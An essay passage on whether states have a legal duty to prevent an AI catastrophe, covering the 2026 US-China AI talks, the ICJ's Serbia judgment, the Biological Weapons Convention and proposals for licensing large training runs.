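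A small state can also use the law to influence the conduct of large ones, even if nothing that happens on its own territory would alter the outcome. Vanuatu has hardly any power over the climate, but it persuaded the United Nations to request the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state can also hold another responsible for breaching a duty owed to the whole international community, without having been harmed itself.

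### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The obvious way for two states to prevent a catastrophe that neither can prevent alone is to make an agreement. Trump and Xi Jinping decided in May 2026 to begin talks about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first round in September, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports.

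At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as one, and who would answer on each side.

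A channel like this would be most useful if an AI agent from one country broke into a power grid or a ministry in the other, because the first government could use it to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The channel would not stop either country from building the agent. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". Trump had previously resisted regulation, so this was a change, but KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would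 be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent described a more specific understanding, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This extends the principle of a 2024 agreement not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Officials had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

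None of this limits what either country may train or how fast. Before the November meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Early agreements can still lead to stronger ones. Miailhe compares them to the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set no binding limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer but gave countries shared definitions and a place to compare data. Scientists reported the ozone hole weeks later, and in 1987 countries agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. But the ozone hole was a visible warning that left time to act, and an AI catastrophe might come without such a warning.

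The talks may also matter legally as evidence of what each government knew. The judges in the Serbian case relied on a record of what a diplomat had told Milošević. Trump has said of AI that the problem is "it may be too super", and Xi has called for joint action against its dangers. After a disaster, neither government could plausibly deny having heard of the risk. A government would gain little by avoiding talks to limit this evidence, since the duty also begins when a state *should* have known of the risk.

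### Is there a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe?

No treaty in force between the United States and China requires either country to prevent an AI catastrophe as such. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China did not take part in negotiating it. Some older duties cover particular ways a catastrophe could happen.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries have joined, requires each state to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. A government might well be in breach if it let a company release a model that it knew could guide people through making one. The duty is clear in this case, and developers already test models for this ability.

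For other kinds of catastrophe, the best candidate is the general rule that a state must take care not to let activities on its territory seriously harm other states. In 2001, the International Law Commission set out what this rule requires for hazardous activities. Its articles apply to lawful activities and treat even a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk that calls for precautions. This approach suits AI much better than that of the Hamm court, which looked at how likely a flood was and gave no extra weight to how bad it would be.

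However, these articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, such as smoke or flood water crossing a border. They would cover an explosion at a data centre, but might not cover software that spreads through the internet and shuts down hospitals, even if people died. The articles are not a treaty, so states can dispute which parts of them are binding.

The judgment on Serbia does not fill the gap, because the International Court of Justice said expressly that it was deciding only what the Genocide Convention requires. It did not claim to set a rule for other treaties or to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent serious wrongs by others. A lawyer can use its reasoning on futility to interpret a duty that exists on other grounds, but can't use the judgment to create one.

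Committing genocide and building advanced AI also differ in substance. Genocide is a crime that no government may defend, and the people of Srebrenica faced identifiable attackers whom Serbia could have pressed to stop. AI development is legal, most uses of the technology are beneficial, and experts disagree about how large the danger is. A state that learns of a planned massacre knows it should try to prevent it, but a government worried about AI might believe, as Bessent does, that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and claim that racing fulfils its duty to prevent harm.

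A court should not accept that claim without evidence. Under the judgment on Serbia, a state must use all means reasonably available to it. A government that chose to race would therefore also have to explain why it had not required safety tests, supported inspections or made its rival a serious offer. It could take those steps and still stay ahead for a while, and none of them depends on how the rival responds.

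Probably no international court would hear the case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented in some form. Bosnia could sue Serbia because the Genocide Convention gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes under it. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it. Both can also veto enforcement in the Security Council.

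Timing is also a problem. Compensation is useless after a catastrophe that nobody survives, and a duty that a state breaks only when the disaster happens gives a court little basis to act beforehand. The Urgenda case is a better model in this respect, because the judges ordered the government to act while the harm was still avoidable. The climate opinion also helps by treating a lack of care as wrongful in itself. A treaty on AI could do the same by requiring each state to license the largest training runs and open them to inspection. A state that failed to do so would be in breach at once, whatever its rivals were doing and whether or not a disaster followed.
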